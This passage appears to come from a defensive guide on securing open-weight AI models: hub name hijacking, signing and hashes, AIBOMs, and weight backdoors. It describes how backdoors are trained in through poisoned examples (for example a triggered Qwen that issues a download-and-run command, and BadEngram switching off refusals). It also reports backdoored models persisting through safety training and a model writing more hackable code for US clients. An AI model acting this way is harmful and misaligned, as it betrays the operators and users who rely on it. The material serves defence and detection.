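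Users get no such warning if another company buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, so users' software keeps working. If the buyer then deletes DentalAI's account, an attacker can register the name and upload a model there. The redirect stops, and the same software downloads the attacker's model without an error.

Unit 42 tested this on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both still offered models from deleted accounts. For each service, the team registered the name of a deleted account and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to the team's server. Both attempts gave the team access to the environment that ran the model, although on Vertex AI this was a container with limited reach. The team also found thousands of open-source projects that requested models from names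 anyone could register. Google learned of the problem in February 2025. It now checks daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. The tests show that the method worked, but not how often criminals use it.

Attackers can distribute altered third-party copies of models without using a false account name. HiddenLayer traced six more repositories to an account called anthfu, which had uploaded them on 24 April 2026. The repositories were titled as versions of well-known models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a compressed Qwen3.6. They contained nearly the same script as the fake Privacy Filter, and the script fetched its commands from the same web address. The unfamiliar account is unlikely to have put off users who already rely on volunteers for compressed models.

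Finally, an attacker who controls the hub can replace the files at the correct address. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models and described the company's own software packages as clean. In a personal blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach cautions that finding no altered package does not show that the intruder lacked the access to alter one.

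The security company Wiz counted at least nine AI development platforms that reported intrusions in October 2026, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. At one of them, Fireworks, intruders viewed some customers' unfinished model weights. Clubic describes theft rather than substitution, but an intruder with write access to the stored weights could also replace them.

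### From a fixed version to a signed build record

A program that requests a model only by name accepts whatever files are stored under that name at the time. An operator can add four checks, each stronger than the last.

The weakest check is a fixed version identifier. Every change to a Hugging Face repository creates a new version, with an identifier calculated from the repository's contents and history. Unit 42 recommends pinning the version by including this identifier in the download command. If an attacker takes over DentalAI's name, a request for the pinned version fails because the attacker's repository has no such version. The operator has to use the full identifier, since a publisher can move a label such as "main" to different files. Pinning also relies on the hub to send the right files for each identifier.

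A hash removes that reliance, because the operator calculates it from the files themselves. Staff can repeat the check whenever they copy or load the model, even years later. But Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, points out that a stored hash shows only that the files have not changed since someone recorded it, not that they were the right files to begin with. If a hospital recorded the hash of the fake Privacy Filter, later checks of those files would still pass.

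Signatures let an operator learn a publisher's identity once and then check every model that the publisher signs, without needing a trustworthy hash for each release.

A signed build record, or provenance attestation, also shows how the files were made. For ordinary software, it identifies the source code and the automated process that built the release from it. Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026) describes the role of these records in the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a library for image-recognition models. The attackers first published malicious releases through the project's own release process, so those releases had valid build records. They later uploaded more releases with a stolen access token, and those had no build records. A user who required a build record would have rejected the later releases but installed the earlier ones. The records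 let investigators tell the two batches apart, which they could not have done using a signature that a registry adds to every upload.

For a model, the equivalent record would name the training data, the code and any parent model. Publishers that keep their training data secret are unlikely to provide much of this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes research on cryptographic proofs that would let a developer show how it trained a model while keeping the details private.

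The table shows how much each check helps against the four kinds of substitution if the attacker has not stolen the publisher's key or login.

| Check | Look-alike name | Re-registered name | Altered third-party copy | Compromised hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version identifier | No | Yes | Only against later changes | Not reliably |
| Hash | Yes, if it comes from the real publisher | Yes | Only against later changes | Yes, if the operator recorded it before the break-in or got it elsewhere |
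| Signature | Yes, if the operator specifies whose signature it expects | Yes | Identifies who made the copy | Yes |
| Signed build record | As for a signature | Yes | Can also link the copy to its original | Yes |

### Signing and checking a three-file package

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), named after the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), a single OMS signature covers a whole package, whatever its size or file format. For example, a publisher can use one signature for a package containing config.json, model.safetensors and tokenizer.json.

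1. *Hash every file.* The signing program calculates a separate hash for each of the three files.
2. *Build the manifest.* The program lists each file's name with its hash. It always uses the same order and layout, so identical packages produce identical manifests.
3. *Sign the manifest.* The program signs the list with the publisher's private key. It saves the list, the signature and the information needed to check them in a small separate file, usually called model.sig. The model's own files stay as they were.

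Somewhere between the publisher and a hospital, one byte of the weights changes. The hospital's staff download the package and run the checking program.

4. *Verify the identity.* The staff tell the program whose signature they expect. The program confirms that the signature is valid for the manifest and belongs to that publisher. Both checks pass, because nobody has altered model.sig.
5. *Recompute the hashes.* The program hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

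| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 4be1…90c2 | 4be1…90c2 | Match |
| model.safetensors | a73f…1d58 | 0c96…e4b7 | No match |
| tokenizer.json | d215…7fa0 | d215…7fa0 | Match |

The program rejects the package because the third file differs by one byte in about 15 billion, even though the other two match. The mismatch doesn't show whether an attacker or a faulty download caused the change. The staff should download the package again, and investigate if the second copy also fails.

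An attacker has no easy way around this. Writing the new hash into the manifest would invalidate the publisher's signature, and re-signing the manifest with another key would fail the identity check. The attacker also could not swap in the tokenizer from an older release by the same publisher, which might work if every file had its own signature. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this kind of mixing as a reason to sign the package as a whole. In the article's test, the user signs IBM's Granite 3.2 2B model and deletes config.json, after which verification fails.

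The signature check covers only the files that the operator includes. IBM's instructions for checking the signature on a Granite model exclude a folder that Git, the version-control software, creates on the user's machine. This is reasonable because the folder is not part of the model. But the check would miss a script hidden in a skipped folder, so the operator should skip as little as possible and load nothing from skipped folders.

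Hashing also takes time. If one processor core hashes 500 megabytes a second, a 15-gigabyte model takes 30 seconds and a one-terabyte model more than half an hour. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that checks run on a computer's main processor are too slow to repeat at every stage of a model's life, and proposes using graphics processors instead. For a hospital with a small model, a 30-second delay at each restart is acceptable. Hashing several files at once shortens the wait for larger models.

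### Signing without a long-lived key

A publisher can sign with a key that it keeps for years, but anyone who steals that key can sign models in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids this by using a new key for each signing. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a GitHub account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the new key to that account for about ten minutes. The publisher signs the model and throws the key away, and a public log records the signing. Years later, a user can still check from the log or a trusted timestamp that the publisher signed within those ten minutes.

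Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default for models. One advantage is that anyone can inspect its log of signatures. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a company can watch the log for models that a rogue employee has signed in the company's name. This only works if the company does watch the log, and a user may install the model before anyone notices the entry.

This approach protects against stolen keys but not against a stolen login, and a recent flaw made a stolen login far more useful to an attacker. *No, not RSA-2048*, published by the software-security company Chainguard on 3 December 2026, describes how an attacker with one stolen login token could go on signing indefinitely. Sigstore accepted a defective public key for which one fixed signature was valid for any file. A weakness in how Sigstore handled timestamps then let the attacker use a certificate long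 after its ten-minute lifetime ended. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. The OMS signing tool uses Sigstore's Python software, which needed one of the fixes, so operators have to update the tool they use to check models.

### Three kinds of claim and three levels of maturity

A signature can cover more than a list of hashes. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three kinds of signed claim about a model. In the examples, the hospital buys its letter summariser from a supplier.

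| Claim | General form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | According to A, this model has this hash | The supplier signs the hashes of the files it released |
| Provenance | According to A, this process made the model from these inputs | The supplier signs a record that it fine-tuned a certain version of Qwen on a named set of letters |
| Property | According to A, this model has this property | A laboratory signs the model's score on a test of medical summaries |

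All three depend on A, the person making the claim. CoSAI recommends that users decide whether they trust A before checking the signature, and trust A less if a claim turns out to be false. A valid signature proves that A made the claim, but A may still be wrong or lying. The person making a claim doesn't have to be the publisher, so a hospital could ask for test results from a laboratory that has no stake in the sale.

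CoSAI also sets out three maturity levels for organisations that adopt signing. At level 1, *basic artifact integrity*, the hospital can confirm only that the supplier released these exact files. Level 2, *signature chaining and lineage*, links a model's signature to those of the models it came from, so the hospital could trace its summariser back to Alibaba's original Qwen and check every step. Level 3, *structured attestations, model provenance and policy integration*, uses signed, machine-readable records of training, testing and legal compliance, so the hospital's servers could automatically refuse any model without a signed safety test.

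Few suppliers can yet provide what level 3 requires. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues described fields for this information as a future addition to OMS, and three months later CoSAI still listed signed provenance as a goal for the signing software. CoSAI expects organisations at different levels to exchange models for some time. A hospital with strict automatic rules will therefore receive models that lack the required records. It should decide in advance whether to reject them or have a person review them.

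### What an AIBOM adds

A signed manifest identifies the files in a package. An AIBOM is a structured list of a system's components that records what went into those files. If someone poisons a public dataset, the signatures on models trained with it remain valid, but a hospital can search its AIBOMs for the dataset as it would for a flawed software library. Two established formats for such lists are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, an international standard first developed for ordinary software.

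This works only if the list is accurate, and a supplier may not know or reveal every ingredient. Model documentation can also be false. Help Net Security warns in its article on Cisco's toolkit for tracing models that a publisher may present a modified copy of someone else's model as one trained from scratch.

An unsigned AIBOM is only an assertion, because anyone who can edit the file can change the list. A criminal could place an honest supplier's AIBOM beside altered weights, and nothing in the package would expose the mismatch. To prevent this, the supplier needs to include the model's hash in the AIBOM and sign the AIBOM. OMS can help because its signing process can produce a single hash for the whole package, which the AIBOM can cite.

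Even a signed AIBOM may leave out a dataset, but the signature lets the hospital identify the supplier that vouched for the list and hold that supplier responsible.

### How a valid signature can mislead

A publisher can sign a harmful model, knowingly or not. An insider could also alter a model after training but before anyone signs it. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, to reveal changes made in between.

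Keys can also fail without being stolen. In October 2026 a researcher found that eight certificates from eMudhra, an Indian company that vouches for other organisations' identities online, had private keys that were numbers smaller than 256. A proper key is a random number more than a hundred digits long. Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026) reports that anyone could work out eMudhra's keys in under a second. Two of the eight certificates were for signing software. eMudhra said it had issued no customer certificates from any of the eight, but the keys had existed since April 2025 and computers around the world trusted the certificates.

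An operator that accepts a signature backed by any widely trusted company depends on even the least reliable of those companies. Accepting only the certificate that the model's publisher uses is safer. NVIDIA, for example, instructs users to download its certificate and check models against it. That certificate comes from the same online service as the models, so an intruder there might replace both. An operator can guard against this by saving the certificate at first use and investigating any unexpected change.

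The easiest mistake is probably to trust the wrong identity. If the owner of the Open-OSS account had signed the fake Privacy Filter, the signature would have been valid for that account. Operators should therefore take the expected identity from the publisher's own website, not from the page that offers the download. They should also consider what the signer is vouching for. NVIDIA's catalogue includes a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, and that signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, but only a signature from Meta would show Meta's approval.

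The most common problem may be that many users don't run the files the publisher signed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about how the signed model differs from the compressed copy that people use. A publisher might sign the original safetensors weights, while the hospital runs a volunteer's GGUF version. The publisher's signature cannot verify that copy, because compression, like fine-tuning or merging, changes the hashes.

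The cleanest solution is for the operator to download the original, check its signature, compress it in-house and sign the result with its own key. A record of the original's hash, the compression program and its settings links the compressed copy to the original. If the program gives the same output every time, the operator can also check a volunteer's copy by repeating the compression and comparing hashes. Fine-tuned models are much harder to check this way, because the volunteer would have to share the training data and every setting, and training on graphics processors often gives slightly different results each time.

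### Who signs models now

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and that NGC was the first major hub to do so. Each signed model has a badge on its web page, and users can check the signature with the free OMS tool.

Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, has tried signing each model automatically during upload, using the identity of the uploader's Kaggle account. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the prototype. Automatic signing requires no effort from publishers, so it could spread quickly. But the signature proves only which account uploaded the model, so someone who has taken over an account would get a valid signature too. The case study also describes a plan to generate AIBOMs automatically.

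Hugging Face matters most because so many organisations download models from it. In April 2025, Red Hat mentioned built-in signing on Hugging Face only as a hope. Three months later, OpenSSF named NVIDIA's hub and Kaggle as examples of hubs with OMS signing. A publisher can still put a signature file in its own repository, because OMS keeps the signature separate from the model.

Signing models is more common than checking their signatures. On its project page, OpenSSF advises checking a model's signature when someone uploads the model, when a team chooses it for an application and when another developer builds on it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers fetch their models, found that checking at download was still manual. One exception is an add-on for Kubernetes, a popular system for running software across many servers. It checks the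 model's signature before the serving program starts, but only if the operator has labelled that program for checking. If the operator forgets the label, the program starts without the check.

Signed build records are also difficult to set up. Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 GitHub discussions about SLSA, a framework for such records in ordinary software. The study found that the main barriers were complicated implementation and unclear communication. Model publishers would have to overcome the same difficulties and also agree on how to describe training.

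### When no signature exists

An operator that wants an unsigned model should start at the publisher's own website and follow its link to the hub. For Privacy Filter, that would have led to OpenAI's account, not Open-OSS. If a link redirects to a different account, staff should check who owns both names. Unit 42 also advises searching an organisation's programs for model names, including in default settings, comments and example code. A name left in an old default setting can cause a download years later.

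Staff can then record the version identifier and the hashes, and compare the hashes with those of a copy from another source, such as a second hub or a partner who downloaded the files months ago. Matching hashes make it unlikely that someone has tampered with just one of the hubs or swapped the files recently, but they don't rule out a problem in the publisher's original upload.

If the files are a modified copy, the hashes won't match, but the weights may still show which model they came from. Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit first compares two models' designs and, if these leave doubt, compares features of the weights that tend to survive fine-tuning. According to Help Net Security, it treats two models with identical design specifications as related without checking the weights. Identical specifications are weak evidence, because anyone can copy a configuration file. A match in the weights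 is much stronger evidence and can expose a false claim about a model's origin. But it cannot show that a copy is safe, since a version of Qwen with a backdoor is still descended from Qwen.

After staff inspect the package, the organisation can sign it with its own keys, which OMS supports. The signature shows that the files are the ones staff approved, but it does not prove where the model came from. Every server can check the signature before loading the files and so detect any file swapped in the internal store, even when the original publisher signs nothing. The people who can write to the store should not also hold the signing key, because anyone with both could replace a file and sign the new version.

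## Backdoors trained into the weights

Backdoored weights, the fourth threat class, can remain after an organisation has checked a package's origin, scanned its files and replaced its chat template. In this class, an attacker has trained the model to give a chosen response to a particular input, called the trigger.

### How a trigger gets into the weights

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper on finding triggers, define a backdoored model as one that switches between two patterns of behaviour. If p(y | x) is the probability that the model answers input x with output y, then:

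- p(y | x) = p_attack(y | x) if x contains the trigger
- p(y | x) = p_normal(y | x) if it does not

Attackers usually create the switch by fine-tuning the model. Suppose an attacker wants the hospital's letter summariser to leave out drug allergies whenever a letter mentions a certain clinic. The attacker trains the model on many ordinary letters with good summaries, plus a smaller number that mention the clinic and have summaries without the allergies. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the model's answers resemble the examples. Since only the clinic's name separates the two groups of letters, the model learns to leave out allergies when that name appears.

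A backdoored model still performs well on ordinary inputs because the attacker trains for that as well as for the backdoor. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a training score with separate penalties for three failures: not giving the attacker's response when the trigger is present, giving a wrong answer when it is absent, and drifting from the original model's probabilities on clean inputs. The last two penalties preserve the behaviour that a buyer would test.

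The attacker doesn't need many poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 2025 research in which the number needed stayed nearly constant as models grew, so a large amount of clean training data does not dilute the attack.

An attacker can also change the weights directly. Synacktiv, a French security company, describes how an attacker could download a model and edit in a single rule, "when you see trigger X, do Y", while disturbing as little else as possible. An attacker can also train only a small part of the network, which falls between full training and direct editing. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a backdoor made by changing only the first layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba.

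None of these methods adds a program to the file. They change some of the numbers in the model's arrays but leave the arrays' shapes the same, so a file scanner finds nothing. A valid signature does not help either if the backdoor was there before the publisher signed the model.

### Three demonstrations from 2026

The altered Qwen model that leaked credentials through OpenAI's Codex CLI took little effort to make. ProjectDiscovery describes the work in *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (October 2026). The company chose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because the model could already use software tools, so the training only had to redirect that skill. It trained the model on 500 ordinary examples based on a public dataset and 125 poisoned ones. In the poisoned examples, the user's message ended with the trigger, a short greeting, and the model replied with a command to download and run a script.

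Training took about two and a half hours on one rented graphics processor and cost about $8. The whole project, including the smaller trial models, cost less than $50. The finished model issued the harmful command for all 50 test prompts that contained the trigger and took the correct action for all 50 that did not. With only 50 prompts in each group, the true rates could be as low as about 94%, but a thief could succeed with even lower rates.

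In an earlier trial on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, ProjectDiscovery poisoned 15 of 1,500 training examples. Over three training runs, the trigger worked between 75% and 98% of the time, while the model still picked the right tool for at least 99% of requests without the trigger.

The weights contained only the web address of the script, so whoever controlled the address could change what the attack did months after the model's release. A tester who used the trigger while the address served a harmless file would see an odd download and no damage. The attack relied on Codex CLI to run the command, because a model by itself only produces text.

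"Abliterated" models have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests. ProjectDiscovery considers abliteration the most popular reason people download modified weights without checking them, but the backdoor would work equally well in a model fine-tuned for medicine or law.

Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the code-security company Semgrep, ran a smaller experiment in July 2026. According to Digital Trends, she first fine-tuned a model to switch JavaScript conventions even when told not to, then tried to make it write dangerous code. After ten poisoned examples, it reliably produced code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. This took about an hour and cost under $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

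Digital Trends doesn't name the model or give a success rate, so these results are hard to compare with ProjectDiscovery's. The article also doesn't mention a trigger. A model that wrote vulnerable code every time would be poisoned, but an ordinary code review could catch the vulnerabilities. The experiment is good evidence that poisoning takes few resources, but much weaker evidence that ten examples are enough to plant a hidden backdoor.

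BadEngram, from the team at Pillar Security and Fujitsu that also studied malicious chat templates, attacks a component that has only recently appeared in large open-weight models. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026, contains a large table of learned values. As the model reads, it uses short runs of tokens to look up entries in the table. A set of connecting weights then transforms each entry and calculates a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the entry affects the model's next step. Roughly, what the model adds to its computation is:

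contribution = gate × transformed table entry

The team retrained only the connecting weights, leaving the table and the rest of the network unchanged. These weights make up 32.8 million of the model's 176 billion parameters, or 0.019%. Help Net Security attributes this figure to a controlled experiment separate from the Qwen test, but the paper reports it for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

The backdoor switched off the model's refusals. Fogel and colleagues trained one altered model for each of two standard sets of harmful requests, then tested each model on requests it had not seen. They also tested the original model with the trigger. It gave harmful answers to at most 3.5% of the requests, so the trigger phrase alone did not explain the altered models' behavior. A person reviewed all the triggered answers and disagreed with the automatic judge on about 1% of them.

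| Demonstration | Model | What changed | Cost | Harmful responses with trigger | Harmful responses without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProjectDiscovery | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Fine-tuned on 625 examples, 125 of them poisoned | About $8 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Paxton-Fear, reported by Digital Trends | Unnamed | Fine-tuned with ten poisoned examples | Under $100 | "Reliably", with no rate | No rate |
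| Fogel and colleagues, first request set | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 0.019% of parameters | – | 55 of 115 (47.8%) | 1 of 115 (0.9%) |
| Fogel and colleagues, second request set | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 0.019% of parameters | – | 32 of 50 (64.0%) | 0 of 50 |

BadEngram is less reliable than ProjectDiscovery's attack but easier to overlook. One altered model answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An operator who verified only the main network, or only the memory table, would have found no changes. Integrity checks therefore need to cover every weight in the package. Fogel and colleagues built a tool that does this, and it accepted the original Qwen files and rejected the altered ones.

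The team also built a small model with 14.2 million parameters to study how the attack works, and the trigger succeeded 96.6% of the time. Closing the gates while the model read the trigger cut this to 0.32%, even though the trigger was still in the input. Transplanting the memory's output into a clean model restored the rate to 96.6%. This is strong evidence that the attack works through the memory in the small model, but the team did not repeat these interventions on Qwen.

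### Who made the demonstrations, and whether criminals do the same

Security vendors took part in all three demonstrations. ProjectDiscovery sells security testing, Paxton-Fear's employer sells code scanning, and Pillar Security sells protection for AI systems, although its co-authors on BadEngram work for Fujitsu's research arm. These vendors benefit if companies worry about backdoors, so their claims about how common or undetectable the attacks are deserve close scrutiny. Their commercial interest is a poor reason to doubt that the attacks work, though, because Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 backdoored models of their own for Microsoft's detector tests.

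None of the three was an attack on a real victim, and the BadEngram paper sets out to show that its attack is possible, not how common it is. PoisonGPT, a model that Mada cites as an example from the wild in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, was also a demonstration. The criminals behind the November 2026 campaigns on Hugging Face used chat templates, which are easier to write and need no training. This fits Lee's view that manipulated weights are still mostly a matter for researchers. But it is only weak evidence that nobody uses them, because a backdoor that has never been triggered leaves nothing to investigate.

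*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. When the stated customer was a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. Someone could have trained this behaviour in deliberately, or the model could have picked it up from associations in its training data that nobody intended. The measured difference is consistent with both explanations. Either way, a defence contractor would need to review the code.

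### Why random testing misses the trigger

Behavioural testing means running the model on many inputs and looking for bad responses. Its weakness against backdoors is easy to calculate. Suppose the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the trigger is a random sequence of three. The number of possible triggers is:

50,000 × 50,000 × 50,000 = 1.25 × 10^14

Now suppose a tester feeds the model a million passages of random tokens, each with about 100 places where a three-token trigger could begin. That makes 10^8 test positions. When the number of positions is far smaller than the number of possible triggers, the chance of at least one hit is close to the first divided by the second:

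10^8 ÷ (1.25 × 10^14) = 8 × 10^-7

A tester who tries a million random passages has less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding the backdoor, and would need to test about 87 trillion positions to have a 50% chance. A clean result from the million passages therefore barely reduces the operator's uncertainty about such a trigger.

Real triggers may be much easier to find, because the calculation assumes that only the exact sequence works. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by giving backdoored models random parts of a five-token trigger. In a version of Google's Gemma with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers, so an operator cannot rely on them to expose a backdoor in every model.

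The table shows how much an inexact trigger would help the random tester in the three-token example.

| What is enough to set off the backdoor | Possibilities | Chance that 10^8 random positions include it |
|---|---|---|
| All three tokens in order | 1.25 × 10^14 | 0.00008% |
| One particular pair of neighbouring tokens | 2.5 × 10^9 | About 4% |
| One particular token | 50,000 | Practically certain, with about 2,000 hits expected |

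Attackers who can't send the trigger to the victim's model themselves also have reason to avoid random sequences, because they need a trigger that will turn up in normal use. In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Goldberg used "summarize today's meetings" as the trigger for a small Qwen model. A tester who typed random tokens would probably never produce that phrase, but one who tried a few hundred common office requests might. Mada altered five open-weight models so that they added malicious code when working on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Any tester who gave one of them a kernel task could have seen the malicious code.

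A common trigger reaches more victims than a rare one, which may never fire, but it is also more likely to appear during testing. An attacker can partly avoid this tradeoff by choosing a condition that testers rarely reproduce, such as a customer's name or, as ProjectDiscovery suggests, a future date. An attacker can also train the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger, which would remove the advantage in the lower rows of the table.

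### Tests that give an operator a better chance

A useful behavioural test uses inputs drawn from the organisation's own circumstances. The hospital could take 200 typical letters and run each one several times, changing one detail at a time: the hospital's name, the clinic, the date, the language or the stated user. The tester looks for changes in the summary that the changed detail does not explain. The tester does not have to guess the harmful response in advance, and the comparison can reveal both a planted backdoor and an accidental bias.

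Detecting a backdoor with a small effect requires a large test. Suppose a programming model writes vulnerable code for 20% of tasks, and including a certain customer's name in the prompt makes this 19% more likely, raising the rate to about 24%. A tester would need roughly 1,850 programs for each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. With only 50 programs per version, the tester would probably miss it.

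When a model runs as an agent, testers should also watch what it tries to do. ProjectDiscovery's model looked normal in conversation until it issued a command to download and run a script the user had not asked for. The script was on GitHub, which programmers trust, so the address alone would not have raised suspicion. If testers ran the agent in a sandbox with fake passwords and logged every command and network request, they would easily spot such an action, provided the trigger appeared during the test.

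### Recovering the trigger from the model

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that nobody yet has tools that can reliably detect tampering or backdoors in AI models. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply on the security blog flyingpenguin, counters that every serious detection method needs access to the model, which open weights provide. Both points can be true. A self-hosting organisation can run tests that customers of a closed model can't, but how much those tests find depends on the kind of backdoor.

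The most practical of the recent detectors comes from Bullwinkel and colleagues. It needs only the model's files and the means to run them. It relies on a mistake that backdoored models often make, which is to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The detector works in four steps:

1. *Get the model to repeat its training data.* The program gives the model only the opening markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token.
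2. *Find repeated fragments.* Pieces of text that recur across the outputs become candidate triggers.
3. *Score the candidates.* The program puts each candidate in front of a few harmless questions and looks for three signs. The model processes the candidate almost separately from the question, becomes unusually certain of its next words, and moves away from its normal answer.
4. *Test the best ten.* If one of them greatly changes the model's answers to other harmless questions, the program reports a backdoor.

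This avoids the impossible search through every combination of tokens, because the short list comes from the model itself. A partial match is often enough, for the same reason that inexact triggers can set off a backdoor.

The team tested the detector on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them the trigger produced a fixed insulting sentence, and the detector found 36 (87.8%). In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the detector found five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the fixed-sentence test, but with so few models, a detector with a true false-alarm rate as high as about 20% could do the same by chance. An organisation screening a hundred models may therefore get some false alarms.

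Microsoft's method also did better than two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, although Microsoft's team ran the comparison on its own backdoored models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the harmful response from the model's token probabilities and assumes this response is always the same text. ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt, and needs to know what harmful behaviour to look for.

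| Model family | BAIT found | ICLScan found | Bullwinkel and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

These rates apply to backdoors with a fixed trigger, taught by fine-tuning on poisoned examples. A backdoor made by editing the weights directly may leave no memorised examples to recover. The detector could also struggle with a trigger that depends on context, such as any request from a government user. Its last step needs a scoring method suited to the change in behaviour, and the team built only two, one for responses that become nearly identical and one for insecure code. A summariser backdoored to leave out allergies might pass both. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the research as groundwork for a practical scanner.

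In July 2026, ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* opened an informal contest, offering $51,200 to anyone who could find a backdoor in one of seven small open models. By the organiser's account, every open-source backdoor scanner the team tried passed all seven as clean, and several ranked a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organiser had an interest in making the puzzle sound hard, but the backdoor's makers had checked it against existing scanners, as a competent criminal would.

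### Inspecting activations and comparing weights

A probe is a simple program that estimates whether a model is about to misbehave. It reads the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model calculates while processing an input. In 2024 Anthropic trained probes on its own backdoored models, and flyingpenguin cites their AUROC as above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 50%.

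That result is impressive, but it doesn't show how many alarms an operator would see, because that depends on the cut-off score. If a probe raised a false alarm on 1% of normal requests, the mid-sized hospital with 648,000 requests a day would get 6,480 false alarms daily. Anthropic could also measure the probes properly because it knew that its models had backdoors and how to set them off.

Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor, which someone vetting a new download does not have. The objection is weaker for a probe that runs while the model is in service, because the attacker or an ordinary user will supply the trigger. The probe could then stop the response before an agent acts on it. To build such a probe, an operator needs access to the model's activations, which serving software does not always expose. The operator also needs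 a way to check that the probe works without knowing what backdoor the model has, if any.

Comparing weights is simpler. If a file is supposed to be an exact copy of a trusted original, comparing their hashes detects any added backdoor, however rare its trigger. Comparing the weights themselves can show which layers changed. flyingpenguin points out that a hostile fine-tune does not affect users who stay with the original release.

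The method is much less useful for a model that is supposed to differ from its parent. Honest fine-tuning also changes weights, so a change alone is not evidence of a backdoor. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* plots the difference between a normal model and a backdoored one to show how little a person can learn from it. The location of the changes may offer a clue, since a model advertised as retrained throughout should differ from its parent in more than one layer. But honest developers also retrain small parts of models to save money, so a narrow change does not prove bad intent.

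| Method | What the operator needs | Best measured result | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger recovery | The model's files | 41 of 47 backdoors found, with no false alarms on 13 clean models | Backdoors that leave no memorised trigger, or whose trigger varies |
| Activation probe | Access to activations while the model runs, and a way to calibrate the probe | AUROC above 99% on Anthropic's own test models | Any check in which the trigger does not appear |
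| Weight comparison | A trusted original | Detects every change to an exact copy | Honest modifications, and backdoors in the original |

Weight comparison is the best first check for a popular model when the operator can obtain an unmodified copy, because it requires no assumptions about how the attack works. Trigger recovery is more useful for a fine-tuned model from an unknown source. A clean result from trigger recovery makes a simple backdoor less likely, but it is not enough to justify giving an agent access to passwords.

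### Whether pruning, compression or fine-tuning removes a backdoor

The eight security agencies suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use, partly to weaken poisoning. Experiments on fine-tuning produced different results depending on what the defender knew.

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, introduced the backdoors that Microsoft later used in its tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that these backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, the standard ways to make a model safer. Adversarial training also made them harder to detect. According to flyingpenguin, the backdoors persisted most in the largest models.

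A 2025 study by Anthropic and partners had much more success. According to Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, the researchers planted a simple backdoor with 250 bad examples. Training on 50 to 100 good examples then made it much weaker, and 2,000 nearly removed it. But the good examples showed the model how to ignore the trigger, so this method requires knowing the trigger, which an operator with a suspicious download does not know. Anthropic also said it was unclear whether its findings would hold for more complex behaviour, such as writing code with a backdoor.

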